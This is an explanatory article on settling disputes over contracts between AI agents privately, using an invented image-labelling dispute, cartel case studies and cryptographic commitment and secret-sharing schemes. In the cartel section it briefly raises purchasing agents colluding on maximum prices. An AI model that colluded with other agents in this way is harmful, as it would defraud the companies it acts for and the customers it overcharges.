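# Settling disputes over contracts between AI agents while keeping the contract terms private

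## A disputed contract between two agents, and who might need to see it

Confidential dispute settlement for AI agents means deciding, without making a contract public, whether one side broke it. It combines the old legal practice of private arbitration with cryptographic techniques for fixing a text's wording, encrypting it and checking it. Companies need it because they have begun to let software negotiate and accept contracts for them, and they often want to keep terms such as price, volume, deadlines and penalties from their competitors.

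An agent here is an AI system that makes or carries out contracts for a person or company, called its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes current agents as working in a loop, in which a large language model plans a step, acts through its available tools, observes the result and then plans the next step.

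It is unclear how much AI agents trade with one another today. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026) reports that agents already buy services and accept terms without human review, and cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that they will handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. Reid and colleagues found less activity when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. Companies had many agents but rarely connected them to one another on purpose, and the agents that dealt with outsiders mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. These consultations are probably the better guide to the present, because the association helps run the protocol, an open standard for recording the terms of agents' transactions. The example below is therefore an invented but ordinary dispute.

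### The dispute

A supplier sells image labelling. A customer's software sends a picture, the supplier's system returns a list of what is in it, and each exchange counts as one call. The supplier's agent sells the buyer's agent 2,000,000 calls in June at $0.012 each, for a total of $24,000. The supplier promises that 99% of the calls will return within 200 milliseconds, and that it will credit the buyer 10% of the price for each full percentage point below that target. It also promises that no customer of similar size pays less.

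At the end of June, the buyer's records show that 96.4% of calls came back in time. That is 2.6 points short, so the supplier would owe a credit of $4,800 for the two full points. The supplier's records show 98.1%, which is 0.9 points short. Since that is less than one full point, the supplier would owe nothing.

Both sets of records may be accurate. The buyer counts 72,000 late calls and the supplier counts 38,000. The supplier's servers could have answered the other 34,000 in time, with network delay making the responses late when they reached the buyer. The contract contains no rule on whether to measure response times at the buyer's end or the supplier's.

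The dispute is between the supplier and the buyer, who are the ones who can sue and the ones who pay. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) states that an agent has no independent legal existence and that what matters is whose authority it carries. Ohio's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as reproduced by the legal database Trellis, allows electronic agents to form a contract for their parties even if no individual reviewed the terms. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, is similar. It treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself grounds for escaping the contract. Businesses may be able to shift that risk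 by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" for companies that want to treat such cases differently.

### Why someone has to read the contract

Suppose the two companies have agreed to arbitration. A neutral arbitrator, who could be a person, a panel or conceivably an AI system, then decides the dispute instead of a court. The decision, called the award, binds both sides. Courts abroad will generally enforce it under the New York Convention, a treaty that covers more than 170 countries, according to the Legal Context Protocol.

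The arbitrator has to work out how the parties agreed to time calls, not simply choose between 96.4 and 98.1, and most of the evidence is in the contract. The word "return" favors the buyer if a call has returned only when it gets back to whoever made it. Clauses elsewhere could favor the supplier, such as one that excused it from faults on the public internet or one that made its own dashboard the record for billing. An arbitrator who saw only the disputed sentence would miss those clauses.

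The sum depends on the wording just as closely. Here is the credit under the actual clause and under two others that the agents might easily have settled on:

| Wording of the credit | On the buyer's 96.4% | On the supplier's 98.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each full point of shortfall (the actual clause) | $4,800 | $0 |
| 10% for each point or part of a point | $7,200 | $2,400 |
| 10% a point, in proportion | $6,240 | $2,160 |

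The summary "10% a point" would fit all three, but under two of them the supplier owes money according to its own figures.

A few lines of code can compute the credit once somebody has decided where to measure and which calls were late. Deciding where to measure takes interpretation. Fisher and McCormack argue that conventional blockchain programs, which must give the same result on every machine, cannot do this because contracts depend on ideas such as reasonableness and good faith. They think AI might be able to. Both have an interest in the conclusion, since Fisher runs a company that keeps blockchain records for lawyers and McCormack heads the arbitration association, but the missing measurement rule is a fair example of the problem they describe.

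Proving which text the agents accepted doesn't help much here either, because the supplier and the buyer hold identical copies and still disagree. Such proof usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The Legal Context Protocol uses a common kind, SHA-256, which turns a document of any length into 64 characters. If the buyer produced a doctored contract with a price of $0.010, anyone could compute its hash and see that it differed from the one recorded on the day of the deal. That would settle whose copy to believe. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a podcast episode from May 2026, McCormack granted that questions about performance and about an agent's authority would remain.

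Payment escrow doesn't settle the dispute either. A third party or a program holds the money until the supplier has performed or someone has decided the dispute. This protects the buyer from a supplier that will not refund and the supplier from a buyer that will not pay, but someone must still decide where the $4,800 should go.

No sensible company would spend $20,000 on lawyers and secure hardware to recover $4,800. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, which covers complex deals, advises that resolving disputes after the fact is uneconomic for high-volume, low-value trade. But an agent can repeat one drafting gap across many contracts. McCormack describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that, through a configuration error, accepts a bad indemnity clause in 12,000 transactions over a single weekend. If the supplier's agent has used the same wording with hundreds of customers, deciding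 where to measure is worth far more than one month's credit, and a procedure that is too expensive for one case may be affordable for all of them together.

### Two kinds of secrecy

The conflict between proving a breach and keeping a contract private is older than AI agents. Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, which developed the idea of contracts partly carried out by software, listed verifiability and privity among the aims of good contract design. Verifiability is the ability to prove to an arbitrator that someone has performed or broken the contract. Privity, a common-law term that Szabo broadened, means limiting knowledge and control of the contract to those who need them to carry it out. The two aims conflict because an arbitrator has to see some of the contents, and Szabo noted that one common result is a contract that stays confidential until there is a dispute.

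In the labelling case there are two secrets to protect, and they need protecting from different people.

One is the contract itself. Both companies know what is in it, and both want to keep it from the market. The supplier would rather its other customers did not see the figure of $0.012. The buyer would rather its competitors did not learn what it pays, or that it labels two million images a month. (There is a public interest here as well, since rivals who can read each other's terms find it easier to coordinate, and PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility of purchasing agents agreeing among themselves on the most they will pay.)

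The other secret is the supplier's contracts with its other customers. The buyer suspects that some customer of similar size pays less than $0.012, and testing this requires seeing what those customers pay and how much they buy. The supplier especially wants to keep these contracts from the buyer, who would use the figures in its next negotiation. The other customers also have reasons to want their terms kept private. They are not parties to the dispute, they may have their own confidentiality clauses, and some may compete with the buyer.

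Keeping the disputed contract's terms from the market is easier than keeping the supplier's other contracts from the buyer. Both sides hold a full copy of the disputed contract, so the buyer can object if the arbitrator misreads a clause or the supplier quotes it selectively. For the other contracts, the supplier decides which customers count as "similar" and which contracts to hand over. The buyer is the only party with a reason to look for omissions, but it isn't allowed to see these contracts, and the arbitrator has no obvious way to tell whether any are missing.

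The measurement records fall between the two. Each company holds its own logs, and it may have to reveal much more than the time of each call to show that its clock was right. For instance, the supplier's server logs could show how close it runs to capacity, and the buyer's could show which of its products use the service and when.

### The possible readers

The public has no part in deciding the case, though some people would like to know the result. Another customer with the same clause in its contract could use the arbitrator's view on where to measure. The public also includes rivals, who have a stronger motive. A competing labelling firm that knew the price could undercut it by offering this buyer $0.0119.

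The counterparty (the other side of the contract) has to be able to answer the case against it. The buyer therefore needs to see enough of the supplier's logs to challenge the 98.1% figure. For the price promise, fairness is also a reason to let the buyer see the other contracts, but commercial secrecy is a strong reason not to.

The arbitrator must read what Szabo called "some of the contents", but perhaps not all of them. To test the price promise, for example, the arbitrator needs prices and volumes but could manage without the customers' names. Arbitrators also seldom work alone, since case managers, secretaries and technical experts may all handle the file, and any of them could leak it or later take a job with a competitor.

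Another possible reader is the technical operator, the company that runs the machines where the documents are stored. It might be a cloud host, an escrow platform or, if the arbitrator is an AI system, the firm that serves the model. Parties can easily forget this reader because nobody decides that it should see the terms. The standard defense is encryption, which scrambles a text so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the public-key form that Szabo describes, the arbitrator would publish one key and keep a second one private. The supplier could lock its other contracts with the published key, and only the private key would open them. This works well against anyone who only stores or carries the file, but not against a reader who has the private key, which must be kept somewhere. Szabo assumed that an attacker who controlled the network could also get into ordinary commercial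 computers and find any keys left on the disk. An operator that runs the arbitrator's machine could get the key without breaking in.

Finally, regulators may need to see the contract, often long after it was made. The American Arbitration Association expects that a court, a regulator or some other reviewer may want to verify an agent's terms well after the deal. A competition authority might be interested in the price promise for reasons unrelated to the buyer's complaint. Two companies can agree to keep their contract from each other's rivals, but they can seldom bind an authority with the legal power to demand documents, so making the terms permanently unreadable to everyone would create its own problems.

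### Four questions for any design

Any scheme for handling the labelling dispute has to settle who may read each document. The buyer may read the June contract but not the supplier's other contracts. The arbitrator may need to read all of them, while the cloud host may not need to read any.

Any procedure for settling the dispute has to specify when the arbitrator can read the contracts. The arbitrator could hold readable copies from the day of the deal, receive them only once the buyer complains, or see the other customers' contracts only after the buyer has given some reason to doubt the price promise. Each delay exposes fewer documents in the many deals that never go wrong.

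The procedure for settling the dispute has to specify what information it will release. Suppose the arbitrator finds that a similar customer paid less and orders the supplier to refund the difference of $2,000. The buyer can divide the refund by its two million calls, subtract the result from its own price, and work out that another customer pays $0.011 per call. It has then learned the number it most wanted from the secret contracts without reading any of them. A finding that said only that the supplier broke its promise would reveal less, though still something.

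The dispute process also has to settle who checks that the supplier handed over every comparable contract, that only the permitted people opened them, and that no one kept a copy. The buyer has the strongest reason to do this checking, but for the price promise it cannot do so directly without reading the contracts that the supplier is entitled to keep from it.

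## How published terms and neutral record-keepers have helped cartels

The supplier and the buyer want to keep their June contract private for commercial reasons, and the secrecy may also benefit customers outside the contract. When a market has only a few sellers, they find it harder to keep prices high together if they can't see one another's contracts. Publishing terms to settle disputes could therefore raise prices. Private dispute settlement carries a different risk, because a cartel (a group of competitors that fix prices or divide up customers) also needs someone trustworthy to check its members' records.

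### Why high prices depend on catching discounts

The economist George Stigler set out the basic argument in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). A few sellers earn more in total if they all charge a high price, but each could earn still more by secretly offering a discount to some of the others' customers. The high price lasts only if the sellers can detect these discounts and punish them, usually by cutting their own prices in return. The sellers don't have to meet or sign anything, as long as each expects the others to notice a discount and retaliate.

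Suppose a second labelling company sells 10 million calls a month. Each call costs it $0.008 and it charges $0.012, the same as the supplier, so it makes a profit of $40,000 a month. It could win the buyer's two million calls by offering them at $0.0115 and earn another $7,000 a month. If the supplier found out and started a three-month price war at $0.009, the second company would earn only $10,000 a month from its existing customers, or $90,000 less over the three months. The discount is worth offering only if it stays secret for about thirteen months. If an authority published every company's prices each quarter, the supplier would find out much sooner, and the second company would do better to keep its price at $0.012.

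A rival that didn't fear retaliation might use a published price to undercut the seller. Published prices are more likely to help sellers coordinate when there are few of them, they sell much the same thing and they expect to compete for the same customers for years.

### Danish concrete

Ready-mixed concrete has to reach the building site within about two hours, so a builder usually has fewer than five plants to choose from. In Denmark in the early 1990s, producers posted rigid list prices and then gave individual customers large confidential discounts. The Danish Competition Council thought builders would get better deals if they knew what others paid, so in October 1993 it decided to publish the actual prices, including discounts.

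Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied how concrete prices changed after the Council began publishing them. The Council collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions, covering two standard grades of concrete. Roughly every quarter, with a delay of about three months, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices. Within a year, average prices for the two grades had risen by 15 to 20%, while inflation was 1 to 2%.

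The change was sharpest around Aarhus, Denmark, where four of the plants supplied nearly the whole local market. The Council released its first figures on April 8, 1994 and its second on July 5. Between April and July, the four plants' prices for the weaker grade rose by 20 to 25%. Early on, prices differed from the average by as much as 30%. By the end of the period, they were within about 2 to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

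Albaek and colleagues think higher demand explains little of the price increase, although Danish construction was recovering from a recession. Concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, it produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. Regional differences also fit the theory. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were so far apart that they may hardly have competed in the first place.

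The main weakness is that Albaek and colleagues had no prices for comparison from regions where the Council published nothing, and the Council refused to share its figures from before 1994. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to publication, but the timing and the convergence in Aarhus are hard to explain without it. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after finding that real prices were approaching list prices only because real prices were rising.

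The Council had released much less information than a contract contains. Its figures were months old, combined many sales and left out customers' names. A public archive of contract disputes could easily reveal more to competitors.

### American railroads and shipping lines

The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads sign confidential contracts with grain shippers. Small shippers complained that this hurt them, and in 1986 Congress required the railroads to disclose certain terms. Fuller, Ruppel and Bessler (1990) found that rates in the Plains region began to rise after the rules took effect. They suggested that disclosure, together with more reliance on posted rates, had helped the few railroads serving the region to coordinate. Albaek and colleagues cite this work, and a 1995 study of Corn Belt routes by Schmitz and Fuller, to support their reading of the Danish case.

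The rail evidence is weaker than the concrete evidence because other conditions also changed. In the late 1980s, demand for American grain exports grew, and the railroads' labor, fuel and material costs changed. Economists recreated the Plains rail market in a laboratory, where participants negotiated under no, partial or full disclosure, and found that disclosure had no discernible effect on prices. The Federal Railroad Administration (1992) reported that railroads and shippers signed fewer contracts after disclosure increased, although the volume moving under contract stayed about the same.

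American shipping moved from published freight rates to private ones in May 1999, when the Ocean Shipping Reform Act took effect. The Federal Maritime Commission's *The Impact of the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 1998* (2001) covers the first two years. Ocean carriers previously had to file each service contract with the Commission, which regulates American shipping, publish its main terms, including the rate, and offer the same terms to any similar customer for 30 days. The Act let carriers keep their rates private and no longer required them to offer other customers the same terms. They still had to publish the ports, goods, minimum volume and duration, and file the whole contract confidentially with the Commission.

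Carriers filed three times as many contracts and amendments as before. Conferences, which are groups of carriers with a legal right to set rates together, almost stopped signing contracts. One transatlantic conference signed 596 in 1998 and three in 2000. The Federal Maritime Commission sampled 1,000 contracts at random and found that 98% were with individual carriers.

This does not prove that secrecy made shipping cheaper. The Commission did not isolate secrecy's effect on prices, and the same Act also barred carriers' groups from forbidding their members to sign contracts independently. That change could account for much of the difference.

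Groups of carriers could still meet and recommend charges, provided that no member had to follow the recommendations. The Commission checked more than 600 contracts and rates against these guidelines. Depending on the route, 34% to 100% of contracts followed the guidelines on surcharges and similar extras, while between none and a little over 60% followed those on general rate increases and the rates for particular goods. One possible reason for the difference is that about 90% of sampled contracts relied on public price lists for some of their charges, so carriers could check one another's surcharges more easily than their basic rates. The Commission put more weight on market conditions, because it found that carriers followed the guidelines more closely in 1999, when ships on the main Asian route were relatively full.

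In the labelling contract, the supplier promises that no customer of similar size pays less than this buyer, which resembles the old duty to match. The Commission noted that carriers had hesitated to give one customer a concession because others could then demand it. The promise has much the same effect, since the supplier might have to give any discount to several customers. Enforcing it protects this buyer but could discourage the supplier from cutting its price for anyone else.

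### When publication lowers prices

Economists are divided over market transparency, according to Overgaard and Møllgaard's *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (2007). Some expect better information to help companies plan and buyers choose, while others expect it to help sellers collude.

Israeli supermarkets provide good evidence that publishing prices can lower them. In 2015 Israel began to require large food retailers to post their stores' prices online. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi compared prices before and after the change using several control groups, which the Danish study lacked. They found that prices fell by about 4 to 5% and varied less from store to store. This seems to be partly because journalists used the data to compare chains, and cheaper chains then advertised the results.

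A supermarket, though, already shows its prices to everyone who walks in, including a competitor's employees. Putting them online saves shoppers a great deal of effort but gives rivals relatively little information they couldn't already get. Unless a negotiated contract price is published, a rival may have no reliable way to learn it. The supermarket also charges the next shopper the same amount, so it has fewer secret discounts that publication could end.

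Secrecy has a drawback for business buyers, who may not know whether they are getting a good deal. Shippers told the Federal Maritime Commission that carriers knew more about the market than shippers did. If hundreds of companies sold image labelling and buyers' agents could compare them all in seconds, publishing prices might well lower prices. If three or four companies had most of the market, publishing prices would be more likely to raise them, as in Denmark, than to lower them, as in Israel.

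### The consultancy that kept the cartel's records

Companies can collude even when their contracts are hidden from competitors. Cartel members can report their prices and sales to one another, but they have good reasons to lie. Albaek and colleagues argue that the Danish trade association, which did not collect members' prices, would have needed an expensive system of checks to do so, because a company that wanted to give secret discounts would also want to misreport them. A cartel can hire an outsider for this, who collects the figures, checks them and keeps them secret.

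AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, kept records for a cartel of producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber. Its ordinary services included running trade associations, compiling market statistics and auditing the figures at members' premises. The cartel began in 1971, and by 1999 it covered more than 90% of a European market worth about €250 million a year.

The cartel had a written contract and a procedure for enforcing it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003), members agreed on market shares, and an independent body closely monitored their detailed sales figures. AC-Treuhand took over the monitoring in 1993. If a member strayed from its share, the cartel arranged compensation or moved customers between members. AC-Treuhand also proposed market shares and mediated conflicts. *Antitrust Alert* (2009), a note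 on the case by the law firm Jones Day, adds that AC-Treuhand audited the quota system and advised members on how to avoid detection.

The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) describes "pink" and "red" papers listing the agreed market shares, which members could not take out of AC-Treuhand's offices. The consultancy also reimbursed members' travel expenses so that the meetings would leave no trace in their accounts.

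Much of this could be good practice in an honest dispute. An arbitrator in the labelling case might appoint an expert to check both companies' logs, keep the logs on a single secure machine and order the party at fault to pay. But the arbitrator would be enforcing a supplier's contract to deliver what the buyer paid for, while the peroxide producers were enforcing a promise not to compete.

AC-Treuhand did similar work in two cartels for heat stabilizers, additives that help PVC plastic withstand heat. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) reports that the consultancy hosted the meetings where the producers made their main decisions, monthly for one product and quarterly for the other.

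| | Organic peroxides | Heat stabilizers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the European Commission's decision | 2003 | 2009 |
| AC-Treuhand's involvement | 1993–1999 | 1993–2000 |
| Total fines | almost €70 million | €173.9 million |
| AC-Treuhand's fine | €1,000 | €174,000 for each of two cartels |
| Company that escaped a fine by reporting the cartel | Akzo | Chemtura |

It is less clear how much neutral record-keepers help cartels. The peroxide cartel collapsed at the end of 1999 because its members couldn't agree on quotas, even with AC-Treuhand mediating. In *Polycentric governance in collusive agreements*, Schmal (2024) analyzed 191 cartels from 2012 to 2018 and found that third parties such as business associations hardly made them more stable. Another statistical analysis found that outside facilitators did make cartels last longer. But researchers can study only known cartels, so a facilitator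 that hid its clients very well would not appear in the data.

### What a neutral has to know

The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 in the peroxide case because the Commission had rarely treated a company in this role as an offender. The consultancy still challenged the fine, arguing that it was not a party to the cartel. In *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Case T-99/04* (2008), the court rejected that argument and held that even a subsidiary role could make a company liable for the whole infringement.

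The heat stabilizer fines went to the EU's highest court, where Advocate General Nils Wahl, the court's adviser on the case, sided with the consultancy, AC-Treuhand. Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues Opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* (2015) reports his view that a consultancy could not be liable for facilitating a cartel if it did no business in the affected market or a neighboring one. The judges disagreed. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), they found nothing in the treaty that limited the ban to companies in the affected market. They worried that such a limit would let active helpers escape liability, including AC-Treuhand, which had known exactly what its services were for.

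Under the ruling, the competition authority must show that a company meant to contribute to the cartel's aims, and that it either knew what the members were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Pavel, in *Navigating the Facilitator's Role in Cartel Dynamics*, finds criteria of knowledge, contribution and intent in a series of European cases. One of them, Eturas, concerned a Lithuanian online booking system whose operator told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts and then built the cap into the software.

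The test protects an arbitrator who decides an ordinary contract dispute in good faith, but it is harder to apply to systems in which nobody reads the contract. Suppose two labelling companies each promise to handle no more than 50 million calls a month and to pay the other $0.002 for every extra call. They could call this a capacity agreement, but an arbitrator who read it would probably notice that two competitors were limiting their output. A program that only compared an encrypted total with an encrypted limit would order the payment without revealing what the limit was for, and its operator might fairly claim not to have known. Hiding the terms from everyone, including the arbitrator, would protect honest companies' secrets, but the arbitrator is the person most likely to notice a cartel.

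The companies themselves would find it harder to claim they didn't know about the collusion. In the PYMNTS example of colluding purchasing agents, a company using one of the agents could face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement.

### Whether courts would catch it

Lawyers answer the worry that private arbitration could shelter a cartel by pointing out that courts can refuse to enforce the award. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court let arbitrators in Japan decide a Puerto Rican car dealer's antitrust claims against Mitsubishi, partly because an American court could check, when asked to enforce the award, that the arbitrators had dealt with those claims. The Supreme Court expected this check to be minimal.

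The European Court of Justice was stricter in *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999). Benetton had ended a watch licensing agreement early, and arbitrators had ordered it to pay damages. Benetton then asked the Dutch courts to annul the award because the agreement broke European competition law, which nobody had raised in the arbitration. The Court held that if a national court would annul an award for breaking national rules of public policy, it must also annul one that conflicts with the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. By the same reasoning, courts can refuse to enforce such an award under the New York Convention.

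Both rulings depend on someone taking the award to court, and Benetton did so because it had lost and wanted to avoid paying. The loser of the labelling dispute might have a similar reason. But to escape a payment of, say, $50,000, a cartel member that had exceeded its quota would have to admit to an illegal agreement, risk a much larger fine and give up the high prices it hoped to keep charging. It also couldn't wait long, because the Court in *Eco Swiss* accepted a Dutch rule that allowed only three months to challenge an award. If the money was already in escrow, the winner wouldn't need a court to collect it. And if the award was confidential, overcharged customers wouldn't know there was anything to challenge.

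AC-Treuhand's clients were caught because some of them confessed. The European Commission gives immunity from fines to the first cartel member that comes forward with decisive information. Akzo did so in early 2000, and Chemtura's application for immunity led to surprise inspections in the heat stabilizer case in February 2003. Judicial review of awards is therefore useful protection when one side wants to get out of a contract, but it is a poor way to find agreements both sides want to keep.

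The American shipping rules offer a stronger check, because the regulator can read the contracts without waiting for anyone to complain. The parties lose some privacy, but much less than if the contracts were published. A log of who had opened the terms could also help an investigator, but only if the investigator already had some reason to ask for it.

### The terms most dangerous to reveal

The most dangerous thing to publish is a recent price that a named seller actually charged, because rivals need it to detect a discount. In the labelling case, that price might be less than $0.012 a call. If the supplier has to pay the $4,800 credit, the buyer's total falls to $19,200, or $0.0096 a call. A supplier could even hide a discount by promising a response time that it expected to miss. Competitors who saw the contract price, the credit formula and the measured performance could calculate the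 real price, so publishing all three would be riskier than publishing any one of them.

Sales volumes are almost as useful to a cartel as prices. The peroxide cartel divided the market by sales and needed detailed sales figures to enforce the division. Rivals would not learn much about the supplier's total sales from the buyer's two million calls, but they might from the figures in dozens of disputes. Customer names make prices and volumes more useful, because the cartel can then see which member has taken a customer from another.

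The promise to return 99% of calls within 200 milliseconds is probably less sensitive. So is a ruling on where to measure response times, because it would not tell competitors what anyone paid. The shipping reform made a similar distinction by hiding rates while keeping ports, goods and contract length public, although it also left minimum volumes public.

Delaying publication would reduce the risk, but the evidence does not show how long a delay would be enough. In Denmark, three months was too short. Labelling prices may change faster than concrete prices and so go out of date sooner, but a long fixed-price contract could remain informative until it expired.

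## Sealing the terms in advance and opening them only in a dispute

The supplier and the buyer can keep prices and volumes out of competitors' hands by sealing the contract on the day they make it. For the June contract, the procedure would run like this:

1. The two agents settle on one exact file, and both sign it.
2. They add a long random number, called a salt, and compute a commitment from the file and the salt. A commitment is a value that fixes a text without revealing it.
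3. They publish the commitment with the date.
4. They encrypt the file and the salt, store several copies, and divide the decryption key among independent holders.
5. If someone files a valid dispute, the holders send their shares of the key to the arbitrator.
6. The arbitrator decrypts the file, recomputes the commitment and compares it with the published one.

If nobody complains, the procedure stops after the fourth step and no outsider ever reads the contract.

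For the June contract, the encrypted copy and the key holders are mostly a backup. Both companies already have the text and the salt, so either can give them to the arbitrator, who can check them in a fraction of a second. The key holders become useful if a company has lost its copy or gone bankrupt. They are more useful for documents that only one side has, such as the supplier's contracts with its other customers, which the supplier might refuse to produce. For an ordinary $24,000 deal, the commitment alone is probably enough.

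### Fixing the wording

The usual formula for a commitment is

C = H(terms, salt)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the one the Legal Context Protocol uses. A good commitment has to be binding, meaning that nobody can find different terms and a salt that produce the same C. The supplier therefore can't come back in July with a contract that allows 300 milliseconds. It also has to be hiding, meaning that someone who sees only C learns nothing about the terms.

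A binding hash function may not fully hide the text. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998), a doctoral thesis on trade between parties who don't trust each other, points out that a hash can leak information about a text even when nobody can recover the whole text from it.

With contracts, the bigger danger is that someone guesses the terms. Suppose a rival has the supplier's standard template, perhaps because it once asked for a quote, and knows that only three entries vary. If there are 10,000 plausible prices, 100 volumes and 20 response-time limits, the rival has 20 million possible contracts to try. Within minutes, an ordinary computer can fill in the template each way, hash each result and compare it with the published hash. The rival learns all three numbers from the contract that matches.

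The salt prevents this because the rival would have to guess it too. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to search.

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Blockchain Efforts Redefine Document Integrity in ADR Cases* (October 2025) describes a service that puts a document's hash on a public blockchain while keeping the file private. It does not mention a salt. Without one, the privacy of a template contract would depend on whether the file contained something unpredictable, such as a digital signature.

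The program must also make clear where the terms end and the salt begins. If it joined them without a fixed boundary, a text ending in "0.01" with the salt "2847" would produce the same string as a text ending in "0.012" with the salt "847", and the supplier could claim either price. Giving every salt the same length prevents this.

The agents also need to agree on the file down to the last character, because "$0.012" and "0.0120 USD" are the same price but have different hashes. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit to a transaction, and that they share a vocabulary for important words, since two agents may understand the same word differently. A form with a required field for where to measure response times would have exposed the gap in the labelling contract before anyone signed it.

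### Opening one clause at a time

If the parties make a single commitment to the whole contract, they have to open all of it to prove any part, but a Merkle tree lets them open one clause without revealing the rest.

Suppose the contract has eight clauses, with the price in clause 2, the volume in clause 3 and the response time in clause 4. A program hashes each clause with its own salt. It then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two and then one, called the root. The agents publish the root as their commitment.

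To open clause 4, the buyer gives the arbitrator:

- the text of clause 4 and its salt
- the hash of clause 3
- the combined hash of clauses 1 and 2
- the combined hash of clauses 5 to 8.

The arbitrator hashes clause 4, combines the result with the other three hashes in order, and checks that this produces the published root. The price and volume stay sealed. Doubling the number of clauses adds only one hash to the proof, so a contract with 1,024 clauses would need ten.

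Each clause needs its own salt. If all the clauses had the same salt, the arbitrator would learn it from clause 4 and could then try the 100 plausible volumes until one matched the hash of clause 3.

In the labelling case, the arbitrator may never need to see the price. If the buyer is right about where to measure, the arbitrator can award a credit of 20% of the month's bill and leave the two companies to work out the amount.

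But a clause can be misleading on its own. The tree would show that clause 4 belongs to the contract, but not whether another clause changes its effect. Clause 7, for example, might excuse the supplier from faults on the public internet. For the June contract, the supplier can answer by opening clause 7. If only one side has seen the full document, nobody else would know that clause 7 exists, so the arbitrator should have the power to open the rest.

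The companies could use the same method for their call records. If each published a root every night, covering about 67,000 of the month's two million calls, neither could rewrite its logs after the dispute began. They could then open only the 34,000 calls on which they disagree, with 17 hashes for each. The logs could still be wrong. Reid and colleagues make the same point about signed records, which show that a company vouched for an entry but not that the event happened.

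### Dividing the key

If the parties encrypt the contract, they must protect the key. A single holder might lose or leak it. Giving copies to five holders makes loss much less likely, but any of them could then read the contract.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this problem by dividing a secret into any number of shares and setting how many are needed to recover it. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each scientist needs only one share, no larger than the secret.

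Here is a small example in which any three of five holders can recover the secret number 7. A program picks two other numbers at random, say 4 and 2, and uses them to write the formula

q(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x²

It then calculates q(1) to q(5), divides each by 17 and keeps the remainder. The five shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9.

A formula of this kind has three unknown numbers, so any three shares are enough to find them. The first three holders can calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 3 = 24 and divide by 17, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret. The first two holders can calculate only 3 × 13 − 3 × 6 = 21 and still need to add the third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing about it. A real key has about 78 digits, and the program replaces 17 with a prime number larger than the key.

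The number of shares required is a compromise between secrecy and reliability. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when the arbitrator needs the key:

| Shares needed | Enough holders are corrupt to open the contract early | Too few holders are available to open it in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
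| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five trustees to unseal the terms protects well against both collusion and lost keys. Requiring all of them is risky because a single lost key can leave the terms sealed. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how this happened in a 2025 online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research. The association had divided the decryption key among three trustees and needed all three to decrypt the result, so that no two of them could collude. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to void the election. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association will now require two of three.

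The table assumes that the holders fail independently, which is optimistic. If they always failed together, five would be no safer than one. If all five keep their shares with the same cloud provider, one outage makes all the shares unavailable, and if they all run the same software, one flaw exposes all the shares. In the 3-of-5 arrangement, a 1% chance of such a flaw raises the chance of early opening from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and a 2% chance of a shared outage raises the chance of a failed release from 0.86% to about 2.8%.

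It would be better to choose different kinds of holders, each with its own software, such as an arbitration institution, a bank, a law firm and two storage companies in different countries. Adding more holders of the same kind wouldn't help much. Bribery can also affect several holders at once, because a contract valuable enough to tempt one of them may tempt three.

Shamir also showed how to replace the shares without changing the secret. The program writes a new formula with the same first number and new random numbers after it. A thief who stole two shares before the change and one after it could not combine them. This works only if the holders delete their old shares.

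A dishonest holder might send the arbitrator a false share. The decrypted file would then be gibberish or fail to match the commitment, and the arbitrator could try another three shares. Five shares make only ten groups of three, so all of them can be tried quickly.

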